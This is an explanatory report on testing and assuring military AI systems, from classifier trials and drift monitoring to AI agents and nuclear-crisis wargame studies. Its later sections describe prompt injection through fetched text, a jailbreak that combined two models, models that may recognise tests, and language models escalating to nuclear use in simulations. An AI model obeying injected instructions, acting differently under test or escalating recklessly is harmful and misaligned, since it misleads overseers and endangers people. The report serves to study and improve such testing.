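The MOD requires both kinds of check to cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Testers could fill the gap at dusk in the assurance case by filming the same vehicles from mid-afternoon until dark and measuring the light. They might find that detection stays near 90 per cent until shortly before sunset and then drops to 60 per cent. The army could set the limit before the drop, to leave a margin, and run another test to confirm that the tool warns analysts when the light reaches that limit.

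That warning needs a trigger other than the tool's own confidence score, which stayed high when the experimental Air Force program failed. A light sensor would be more reliable.

Safe behaviour outside the domain depends on the system's job. The directive distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails operational, meaning it keeps working after something goes wrong. The vehicle-flagging tool can fail safe by removing its boxes and prompting analysts to search the video themselves. A missile-defence system under attack may have to keep operating in a reduced mode, because switching it off could be more dangerous.

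Testers also have to consider combinations of conditions. Five conditions, such as light, weather, height, camera angle and ground, with four settings each, give 1,024 combinations. The American manual suggests combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between inputs. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can test every pair of settings at least once, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, snow and a steep camera angle. Testers therefore need analysts' knowledge of the border as well as a good sampling plan. Even with both, there are limits to what a clean set of results can prove.

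### Four kinds of American test

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) has published separate frameworks for testing models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational use. The frameworks distinguish failures that a single score would combine.

Model testing examines the trained model by itself. Typical measures are precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real vehicles that the tool flags). In the invented test, precision was 97 per cent and recall was 90 per cent.

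In systems-integration testing, engineers run the model on the equipment that will carry it. They may have to compress the model to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may produce different outputs from the one that passed the laboratory test. A weak radio link could also blur the video so much that small vehicles are no longer visible.

Human-systems testing has analysts use the tool. The American manual requires operational testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it operates outside its expected conditions. They must also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

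Operational testing checks whether a unit can do its mission with the system under realistic conditions. A battalion might find that flags arrive too late to redirect a patrol, or that opposing troops move only at dusk.

An older division separates developmental from operational testing. According to the National Academies, developmental testing helps engineers design a system and checks that it meets its technical specifications and contract, while operational testing concentrates on tactics and operating concepts. The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, and the 2024 manual covers operational and "live fire" testing. Live fire testing checks whether a system can survive attack and whether a weapon has its intended effect.

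The manual is binding across the department and applies to every acquisition pathway. Its main demands are:

- **Data plan:** each programme must document how it prepared its datasets, what their limitations are, and how it will keep supplying data for updates.
- **Access:** testers must be able to examine the training data and the model's technical specifications, which programmes have to secure in their contracts with suppliers.
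- **Attack:** live-fire testers must include data poisoning, misleading inputs, and attempts to learn about a model by questioning it.
- **Life after fielding:** each programme must have a monitoring plan and must set criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests.

The guidebook is advice for government test teams, so it does not bind programmes in the same way. It explains that testers can no longer aim to cover everything, because models can react sharply to small changes in input, depend on their training data in complicated ways, and change often during development. Results from particular tests are therefore hard to generalise. The guidebook recommends involving testers early and applying formal methods, which use mathematics to establish properties of a system. Engineers might be able to prove that the vehicle-flagging tool always displays a warning when the light sensor's reading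 drops below its limit, but not that it recognises an armoured carrier, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what one looks like on video.

Both documents were still current in mid-2026. In July 2026, the US Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed the manual with its original date and no changes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* had no revision of the guidebook by late June. But the rules around them have changed. The log records a new process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and a change to the department's main acquisition instruction in April.

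The manual excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions. Both documents work best for tools like the vehicle-flagging one, which learn from labelled examples and give answers that a tester can mark right or wrong.

### Handover and monitoring

When a development team hands a system to its users, responsibility passes too. In Britain, each defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer handing over the system must ensure that the receiving organisation has working arrangements for accountability, and the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they can see its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Otherwise, a second brigade borrowing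 the vehicle-flagging tool would know its 90 per cent detection score but not its weaknesses with nets and at dusk.

Once the tool is in use, the MOD requires its owner to monitor both the operating environment and the tool's performance. The environment is easier to monitor because software can compare each day's video with the training clips for brightness, height, camera type and background without needing the correct answers. A growing difference is a sign of distribution shift, which means that the data in use differ from the data the system was built and tested on. Engineers usually call a gradual shift "drift". The comparison would detect ploughing, snow or a new lens, but it might miss a new enemy vehicle in familiar fields.

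To monitor performance, someone has to know the right answers. Analysts can easily count false alarms because they look at every flag, but misses are much harder to count. In the invented border example, the tool leaves 9,683 of every 10,000 clips unflagged, and two of those contain military vehicles. A person checking unflagged clips at random would have to watch about 4,800 on average to find one miss. The army could learn more by driving its own vehicles through the area at known times and counting how many the tool flags. This would reveal a drop in detection within days, though only for the vehicles the army owns.

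Incident reports can catch what routine measurements miss. The monitoring stage in *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool produced with Dstl, includes reporting incidents and malfunctions and acting on those reports. A useful report would need the original clip, the model version, the settings, the score and the analyst's response. If it recorded only that the tool missed a tank, engineers could not tell whether the cause was a camouflage net, a bad update or a poisoned label.

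Monitoring achieves little unless someone has decided in advance what will trigger action. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), advises programmes to re-evaluate survivability and lethality, "and potentially effectiveness", when the environment, threats or targets change significantly. For the vehicle-flagging tool, effectiveness should come first, because a change of season may well stop the software from finding vehicles but does little to help an enemy destroy the drone.

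### How an update can undo earlier evidence

Suppose monitoring shows that snow is making version 4 useless on the border. The supplier adds thousands of snow clips, retrains the model and delivers version 5, which works well in snow. The army then runs version 5 on the 500 vehicle clips that it used to test version 4 on dry farmland. These results are also invented:

| Test clips | Flagged by version 4 | Flagged by version 5 |
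|---|---|---|
| 440 showing armoured vehicles | 396 (90%) | 420 (95%) |
| 60 showing military trucks | 54 (90%) | 30 (50%) |
| All 500 | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) |

Version 5 has the same overall score but misses half the trucks. The snow clips showed many armoured vehicles and hardly any trucks, and the model lost part of what it had learned as it adjusted to them. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. To catch it, JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. The usual method is regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. In this case, checking the overall score alone would not have revealed the loss.

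The rest of the assurance case needs to be reviewed too. If version 5 wrongly flags 4 per cent of empty clips instead of 3, analysts on the border will face about 100 more false flags in every 10,000 clips. Snow is now inside the domain, so the old test of the snow warning no longer applies. The trials with nets and decoys show only how version 4 reacted. The analysts who did better with the tool had learned how version 4 behaved, and may now assume that no flag means no truck. The MOD requires users to take part in testing after retraining as well as before the first release. The records for the original training clips are still valid, but they now cover only part of the data.

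A small test can be enough for an update that changes only the colour of the boxes, but that is a poor assumption whenever someone retrains the model. The American manual warns that separate training runs on the same data can produce different models, so even retraining with no new clips calls for fresh evidence. Changing an AI agent's tools or memory could have a similar effect.

Testers can narrow the search with differential testing, which the manual also suggests. They would run both versions on a month of recorded border video and look at the clips where the outputs differ. Nobody has to label the whole month, and a cluster of trucks that only version 4 flagged would stand out quickly. Testers would still need the withheld test set, because this method cannot reveal errors that both versions share.

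The manual also expects testers to support returning to an earlier version or a safer mode when problems appear. Going back to version 4 would restore the system's ability to detect trucks but lose the improvement in snow. In January the army might do better to keep version 5, have analysts search for trucks themselves, and ask the risk owner to accept that arrangement until a corrected version arrives.

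### Retirement

Official guidance gives much less detail about the end of a system's life. The lifecycle section of JSP 936 has headings for every stage from planning to modification, but none for retirement. The directive does tell planners to consider how they will manage obsolete hardware, software and data, and its security rules cover disposal. *Principles into Practice* lists decommissioning as a separate stage, intended to prevent residual risks.

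For the vehicle-flagging tool, sensible grounds for withdrawal would include a detection rate that retraining cannot restore, a supplier that no longer fixes faults, and a camera the army can no longer replace. The programme team should set these grounds before the tool enters service, because it is easier to grant another extension to a tool in daily use than to withdraw it. Analysts who have relied on flags for years may also have lost the skill of searching video without them.

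Retiring the tool takes more than deleting the program from the analysts' computers, because copies may remain on drones, in other units or with allies. The model may also be classified, because JSP 936 gives a model trained on classified data at least the same classification as those data. The army would want to keep the final model, its cards and its test results in a secure archive, so that investigators could reconstruct what the tool showed an analyst on a particular day.

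### Does the American buying process ask for these checks?

Many of these checks depend on decisions that programme offices make before development starts. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether those offices can learn what to do from the official guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway. This is the Pentagon's main route for acquiring software, in which teams plan a programme and then deliver it in short cycles.

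They invented two programs and followed both through the planning phase. One combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other plans fuel-efficient flights by conventional calculation, with no machine learning, so a gap that affects only the targeting program is probably due to AI. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance "explicit", "partial" or "absent". The targeting program received these ratings:

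| Concern | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | No minimum content for data origins, labelling quality or dataset versions |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The AI-specific advice sits outside the core testing rules |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Drift, retraining triggers and performance limits only partly specified |
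| Human oversight | Partial | Good principles, but no standard review points or decision criteria |

Lugo and Davis gave testing its rating only because they counted supplementary guidance from the CDAO. A team that overlooked this guidance might test a targeting model as if it were ordinary software. The missing release record could also hinder an accident investigation, because investigators might be unable to tell a software attack from poisoned data. The existing rules on data, testing and traceability were generally adequate for the flight planner. Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch within the existing pathway and more specific planning documents.

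One of the two authors did all the coding, and only that author had direct experience of defence acquisition, so the study has no measure of whether a second expert would agree with the ratings. The study also assesses what the guidance contains, not what programmes do.

A larger weakness is that the list of documents Lugo and Davis collected in November 2025 omits both the 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebook. It includes the department's 2020 testing instruction, although DOT&E states that a newer instruction has replaced it for operational and live-fire testing. The manual partly fills several gaps in the table by requiring programmes to document their datasets, track data and model versions, and set criteria for retesting after fielding. The guidance is therefore probably stronger than the ratings suggest, at least for programmes whose staff know the manual exists. The omission also supports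 Lugo and Davis's complaint that the rules are scattered.

The manual still leaves the hardest decisions to each programme. It requires the manager of a tool like the vehicle-flagging one to define what will trigger a new test, but it sets no limit on how far detection performance may fall before the tool must be retested.

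## How much can testing prove?

Before fielding the vehicle-flagging tool, the army might test it on a few thousand clips. In service, the tool could process that many in a day. The test results usually prove less about those later clips than the size of the test suggests, as simple arithmetic shows.

### What a clean run of trials establishes

Suppose testers define a failure, such as missing an armoured carrier in plain view, and then run n trials without seeing one. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce a clean run no more than 5 per cent of the time. To show at this 95 per cent confidence level that the failure rate is below p, they need:

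n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small failure rates the answer is close to 3/p, so a claim ten times as strong takes about ten times as many trials.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The confidence level describes how often the test would give a misleading result. A tool that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing a 299-trial test, so an army that tests twenty such tools should expect about one to pass. A single failure raises the number of trials required from 299 to 473. If developers then retrain the model to fix the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

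Spreading a fixed number of trials over several conditions reduces what they can prove about each one. Suppose the army runs 300 trials without a failure, spread evenly over ten conditions such as snow, haze and low sun. Together they bound the failure rate at about 1 per cent, but only for missions with the same mix of conditions. The 30 trials in snow bound the failure rate there at only about 9.5 per cent, so the tool could be missing nearly one vehicle in ten in snow. If the testers want all ten bounds to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, each bound rises to about 16 per cent.

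Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of the ten conditions would take 2,990 trials in total, all without a failure. Doing the same for all 1,024 combinations of light, weather, height, camera angle and ground would take about 306,000. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and warn that a single field demonstration may not reveal its weak points.

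Testers of older equipment need far fewer trials because physics lets them estimate results between the conditions they test. If a gun is accurate at 10 kilometres and at 20, it is probably accurate at 15. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the US Department of Defense's test office, explains that comprehensive testing of a complicated system depends on this kind of interpolation, and that machine learning has no underlying theory to support it. Aircraft behaviour can also change abruptly, but engineers know to look for this near the speed of sound. According to the department's guidebook on AI testing, testers usually cannot predict where a trained model's behaviour will change abruptly, and these changes can occur throughout its normal range as well as at the edges. Standard test designs therefore tend to make these models look more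 predictable than they are. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

### When real targets are rare

In the assurance case, the false-alarm claim failed because military vehicles were much rarer on the border than in the test. The same thing can happen to a more accurate tool. Suppose a new version detects 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else, and that one object in 200 is a real target. For 10,000 objects, the results would be:

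| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Alerts | about 47 | 199 | about 246 |

Only about one alert in five is right. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), then:

share of alerts that are right = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Better detection would hardly help here, because a tool that found all 50 targets would still raise 199 false alarms. The share of correct alerts would rise only from 19 to 20 per cent. For nine alerts in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, or one harmless object in 1,900. Even if the tool raised no false alarms during testing, testers would have to show it about 5,650 harmless objects to demonstrate that rate.

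Contracts can lead developers to build systems that raise too many false alarms. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical-weapons detector whose developers are paid for the attacks it detects. They therefore penalise missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms may rise until the detector is unusable. The guidebook also cautions against optimising a generic score that combines both kinds of error, because its weighting may not match commanders' priorities.

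The base rate also depends on what the enemy does. If vehicles mass on the border until one object in 20 is a real target, 71 per cent of the tool's alerts will be correct, with the same error rates as before. Analysts who learned in quiet months that four alerts in five are false could then dismiss alerts in the week when most are real. The army cannot learn from range tests what the base rate will be that week.

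### Why the formulas flatter the system

These formulas assume that trials are independent, that testers know the right answers and that test conditions resemble those in the field. They also assume that the system behaves consistently, which is a particular problem for AI agents because their errors can build up over many steps and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

Trials taken from video can easily lack independence. If testers cut 300 clips from ten flights, all the clips from one flight share the same weather, camera and fields. In the extreme case, all the clips from a flight succeed or fail together, and the army has only ten independent trials. If the system makes no errors, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on finding landmines in drone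 images, in which a detector's accuracy was 99.3 per cent on a test set only partly kept out of training and 71.5 per cent on one kept out completely.

Lekhak and colleagues also checked, frame by frame, the labels used to score detectors on a public set of landmine images. They found missing labels, badly placed boxes and, in the images from the United States, swapped labels for the two types of mine. Correcting the swap raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 percentage points, with no change to the detectors themselves. Testers should therefore check the labels before attributing a good or poor result to the tool.

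The researchers then trained 35 versions of detection software on the corrected images from Italy and tested them on the American ones. All 35 were less accurate on the American images. The version with the best overall score in Italy found 85 per cent of the mines there but 40 per cent in the United States, while the most robust version fell from 81 to 68 per cent. An army that chose its software by the Italian results would have picked the first version over the more robust one. Larger versions were not consistently more robust.

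The mines were realistic replicas. The American images also differed in slope, viewing angle, distance and the mines' appearance, so the experiment shows how large the loss can be but does not separate its causes. Many detectors lost more recall than precision, which is dangerous because an analyst can see a false alarm but not a missed mine.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift:

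- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs. Snow covers the fields, or a worn camera mounting blurs the video.
- **Label shift** changes how common each right answer is, while each kind of object looks the same as before. The drop from half the clips in the test to one in 500 on the border was a label shift.
- **Concept shift** changes the right answer for the same input. If the enemy starts moving troops in ordinary farm lorries, a picture that used to show a harmless vehicle now shows a military one.

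Comparing new images with the training set would not reveal what the lorries are carrying. That takes intelligence from another source.

Vehicle detectors also become less accurate in new places. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study with the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the loss to differences in weather, road layout, vehicle types and camera settings. The study's method for adapting a detector to a new area improved average precision by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original area alone. The gain is useful, but the army has to know where it is going early enough to adapt the detector.

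The US military's own figures show a similar drop. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Maven has changed since then, but the data show that an overall average can hide much lower accuracy in poor conditions.

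In the Air Force trial of 2021, the sensor and its viewing angle changed. General Simpson blamed the training data for the program's misplaced confidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that better data are hard to get because armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles at will. The same shortage affects testing, since an army with no pictures of a missile from a given angle can neither train a model on that view nor find out that the model fails on it. Simpson did not say how many images his 25 per cent figure was based on, so the case is better evidence that such a collapse can happen than of its usual size.

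### When someone is trying to cause the failure

Random trials estimate how often a tool will fail by chance, but an enemy does not pick conditions at random. If a tool fails in one situation in a thousand and the enemy learns which one, the enemy can keep creating that situation, and the tool will fail close to 100 per cent of the time.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a small demonstration that Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad, and US Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the sensor without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.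 According to Phil Root, a DARPA official, the system detected none of the eight.

The story is Root's recollection, retold by Scharre. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the account appeared to refer to an early prototype test, and that the team exceeded expectations in a harder experiment afterwards (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). The agency had not read the book, so its reply does not confirm the details, and it gave no figures. Scharre says the result does not show what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about current systems.

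If the account is accurate, though, it is good evidence that a few failures in well-chosen tests can settle whether a system is reliable when a few successes cannot. If the system had caught all eight Marines, the result would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 31 per cent. Eight evasions in eight attempts show that tricks like these worked more than 69 per cent of the time, though that figure should be somewhat lower because some of the Marines moved in pairs, so their attempts were not independent.

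Ordinary camouflage still works against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets at the front because all the targets there are camouflaged. He is describing his own experience, not a controlled trial.

Researchers also study printed patterns designed to confuse detection software. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested such patterns on vehicles seen from above. The patterns succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time in simulation, but a physical trial showed no sign that they worked. The researchers report that the trial could only rule out success rates above 13.3 per cent, so the simulated figure could still be right and a defence ministry would not have grounds to record the threat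 as disproved. By the zero-failure formula, about 21 trials without a successful attack would give the same bound.

Other physical tests give mixed results. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that printed patterns lowered a detector's confidence outdoors, but the arrangement that worked best on a computer was not the best one in the field. Earlier work that Shrestha and colleagues cite concluded that the real threat may be smaller than digital tests suggest. Digital trials alone are therefore poor evidence, because they can exaggerate an attack and direct a defender's attention to the wrong version of it.

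### What other methods add

In red-teaming, a team deliberately searches for ways to make the system fail. Each trial guides the next, so a team that discovers a weakness at dusk can then try dusk with nets. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends this kind of search for worst-case behaviour because an ordinary test plan can miss failures that lie between its test points. Any failure the team finds proves that the system can fail in that way. If the team finds none, the zero-failure formula does not apply, because the trials were not a random sample. How much the result proves then depends on whether the team was as inventive, well-informed and persistent as the enemy will be.

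Simulation can cheaply run thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous or rare to stage. The guidebook quotes advice from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to explore thousands of simulated cases and then use real trials to check that the system behaves the same way in the extreme ones. Without that check, 30,000 simulated trials without a failure show a failure rate below 0.01 per cent only in the simulator. A trained model may react to details that people ignore, such as sensor noise or the exact texture of mud, and the simulator's designers may have left them out. The guidebook also warns that real trials under some operating conditions cannot validate a simulation of other, untested conditions where behaviour may change sharply. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, see more promise in using simulated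 data to develop future models than in simulating a trained model to test it. Simulation is most dependable for finding possible failures and deciding which live trials are worth paying for.

Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which works on video that nobody has labelled. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, if they brighten a clip slightly, the tool should flag the same vehicles as before. A different result reveals a fault, but a matching result doesn't prove the tool is correct, because it may have been wrong both times.

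Formal methods can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, which no number of trials can do. For example, engineers might prove that no change in brightness up to a stated limit will remove the flag from a particular clip. Jordan and Sparrow point out that proofs made early in development can rule out whole classes of problem and so make some tests unnecessary. However, large networks are difficult to verify. The guidebook gives the example of Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons. Networks of that size have some uses in safety-critical work, but many modern models are far larger. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers. And a proof about brightness gives no assurance about other changes, such as a new type of net.

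The remaining option is to accept that the model will sometimes fail and limit what happens when it does. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the model during use and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative when the model appears unreliable. For example, a light sensor might hand the search back to the analysts at dusk. Testers then have to examine the monitor, the switch, the alternative and how they interact. If the alternative is a person, the guidebook adds attention, fatigue and response time. Even a correct warning is little use if it comes after the analyst has reported the flag. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that judging shift detectors only by their accuracy overlooks how long they take to decide.

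With runtime assurance, testing the monitor can take about as many trials as testing the whole system directly. If the model fails in fewer than 1 per cent of cases and the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of those failures, fewer than one case in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. Showing that directly would take nearly 30,000 clean trials. Testing the model and the monitor separately would take 299 clean trials each, but the monitor can be tested only on occasions when the model fails, and a model that fails 1 per cent of the time would take about 29,900 trials to produce 299 failures. Testers can save time by causing failures on purpose, with blurred video or a net over a tank, but the saving is real only if the monitor handles staged failures in the same way as the ones it will meet on the border.

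## What changes when the system is an AI agent?

The vehicle-flagging tool is a classifier, so a tester who knows what a clip shows can mark its output right or wrong. An AI agent uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools and a memory. Suppose the army sets up an agent to warn a brigade of any military build-up on the border. The agent might read the tool's flags, request a second drone flight, search old intelligence reports, draw on its notes from last week and draft three options for moving a patrol. No engineer specified that sequence in advance, and the agent may follow a different one tomorrow.

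According to the news site MeriTalk, the US military unveiled a programme of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. It is the second of seven priority projects in the military's AI strategy. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on Palantir's command software, which also underpins the Maven Smart System, and on technology for coordinating agents from Lumbra, a smaller company.

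According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders stay in charge of every decision. That makes it a decision-support system. But agents that choose which sources to search also affect which options a commander sees, so they influence the decision.

The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout, and also "aggressive timelines". It is still hard to establish by testing whether an agent works, but agents are already common in the department's everyday work. Its AI office, the CDAO (2026), reports that staff deployed hundreds of thousands of them in the first six months of GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform. A month before the launch, Stanley (2026), who heads the CDAO, told Congress that the question for AI-enabled warfighting in general was "not whether it works" but how to extend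 it to more than three million users.

### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a mistake at one step does not affect the others. The chance that it completes 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Over 100 steps, the chance is about 37 per cent. To complete 50 steps without a mistake 95 per cent of the time, the agent could make no more than about one mistake in every 975 steps.

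In practice, an agent's steps depend on one another, because the output of each becomes the input of the next. If the border agent mistakes a lorry for an armoured carrier at step 3, it may send the drone down the wrong road at step 4 and search the wrong reports at step 5. It may also discover the mistake at step 6 and recover. With a 1 per cent error rate at every step, the share of 50-step runs without a mistake could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no run contains more than one, to 99 per cent, if all the mistakes fall in the same few runs. An army therefore cannot work out from the error rate for single steps alone how often the agent will complete a run without a mistake.

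Testers can avoid the problem by counting whole missions. By the zero-failure formula, 59 missions without a failure would show that fewer than 5 per cent fail, regardless of how mistakes cluster within each mission. But the missions must then be independent of each other, and an agent that keeps its memory from one mission to the next violates that condition too.

### What testers take for granted

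Memory is one of several features of agents that conflict with ordinary testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They also interviewed a dozen experts from among their own contacts. They then asked what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions, in four groups, all of which agents weaken.

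| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into kinds that testers can sample | The agent puts together new plans as it works |
| | Testers know what the inputs will be | The agent chooses what to look up |
| | The list of connected tools and systems is fixed | Tools and further agents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Small differences grow from step to step |
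| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no new software version |
| | The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts that pass alone give a good guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification fixes |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in in time | The agent works fast, adapts and delegates |

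Richard and colleagues illustrate the groups with invented command scenarios. In the scenario for specifiability, an agent tracks which units are available across a theatre and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and another removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignment", try one and consider the type covered. The agent also decides which logistics feeds and reports to consult, and text it fetches can contain instructions that the model follows as if they were orders. Checking the text's format would not prevent this.

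In the stability scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a group of warships, and each new watch officer inherits it. The agent carries forward both actual sightings and its own inferences from earlier ones, and the picture does not distinguish between the two. After some weeks, the agent's behavior is affected by stored inferences that did not exist when testers examined it. The software version has not changed, so nothing triggers a new test. The navy could wipe the agent's memory at every change of watch, but then it would lose the continuity it wanted the agent for.

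Composability problems can arise when a planning agent divides a campaign among three other agents, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each might produce a sound plan, but the plans might assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. The conflict would appear only when the planning agent combined them. Staff officers used to do this coordination, and their conversations also served as a check, which is lost when agents do the work instead.

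Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The study did not involve a military system, but it shows that models that pass safety tests separately can still produce unsafe outputs when combined.

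In the supervisability scenario, the agent that reallocates units produces proposals as fast as the situation changes. Officers therefore have the least time to check each one when the fighting is most intense, and approval can become a habit. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models vary widely in when they pass a decision to a person, and that neither a model's size nor its design predicts this. Extra training improved the models' choices, but the experiments covered only predictions with two possible outcomes. An army that wants the agent to ask for help when it is unsure would still have to measure how the model it plans to use behaves.

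With these assumptions weakened, a programme can follow every testing rule and still learn little about the system in the field. Suppose testers examine the border agent in March, using realistic missions, keeping their data separate, recording the version and filing a complete report. By June the agent has three months of notes, two new data feeds and an extra agent to delegate to. Everything in the March report is still true, but the assurance case can no longer rely on those findings to hold for the agent in use.

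Richard and colleagues tested no agents themselves. They mostly inferred the strain on testing from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and they could not see classified programmes or unpublished informal practice. Their findings therefore do not show that any particular system, including Agent Network, is badly tested.

### What the wargame experiments measured

Experiments with language models in simulated crises provide some of the missing measurements. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about nuclear policy. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of 380,560 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the options ranged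 from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on crises, depending on the model, and nuclear use itself in under 2 per cent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent of the time they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Jensen and colleagues reshuffled the options for each answer, which may explain some of the disagreement, although order had little effect overall. Greater consistency did not mean greater restraint, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

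In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through whole crises, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concession options.

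Part of the gap between 95 per cent and under 2 per cent comes from what the researchers counted. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If those decisions were independent, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of such games. The rest could come from the different models, the pressure of an opponent or the way Payne wrote the scenarios.

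Deadlines had a large effect. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A tester who tried only open-ended crises would have concluded that the model was cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but two of these were GPT-5.2's and happened because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one.

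Language can matter as much as time pressure. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which they advised a nuclear-armed country facing a defenceless rival, and ran each version 30 times. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding one to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

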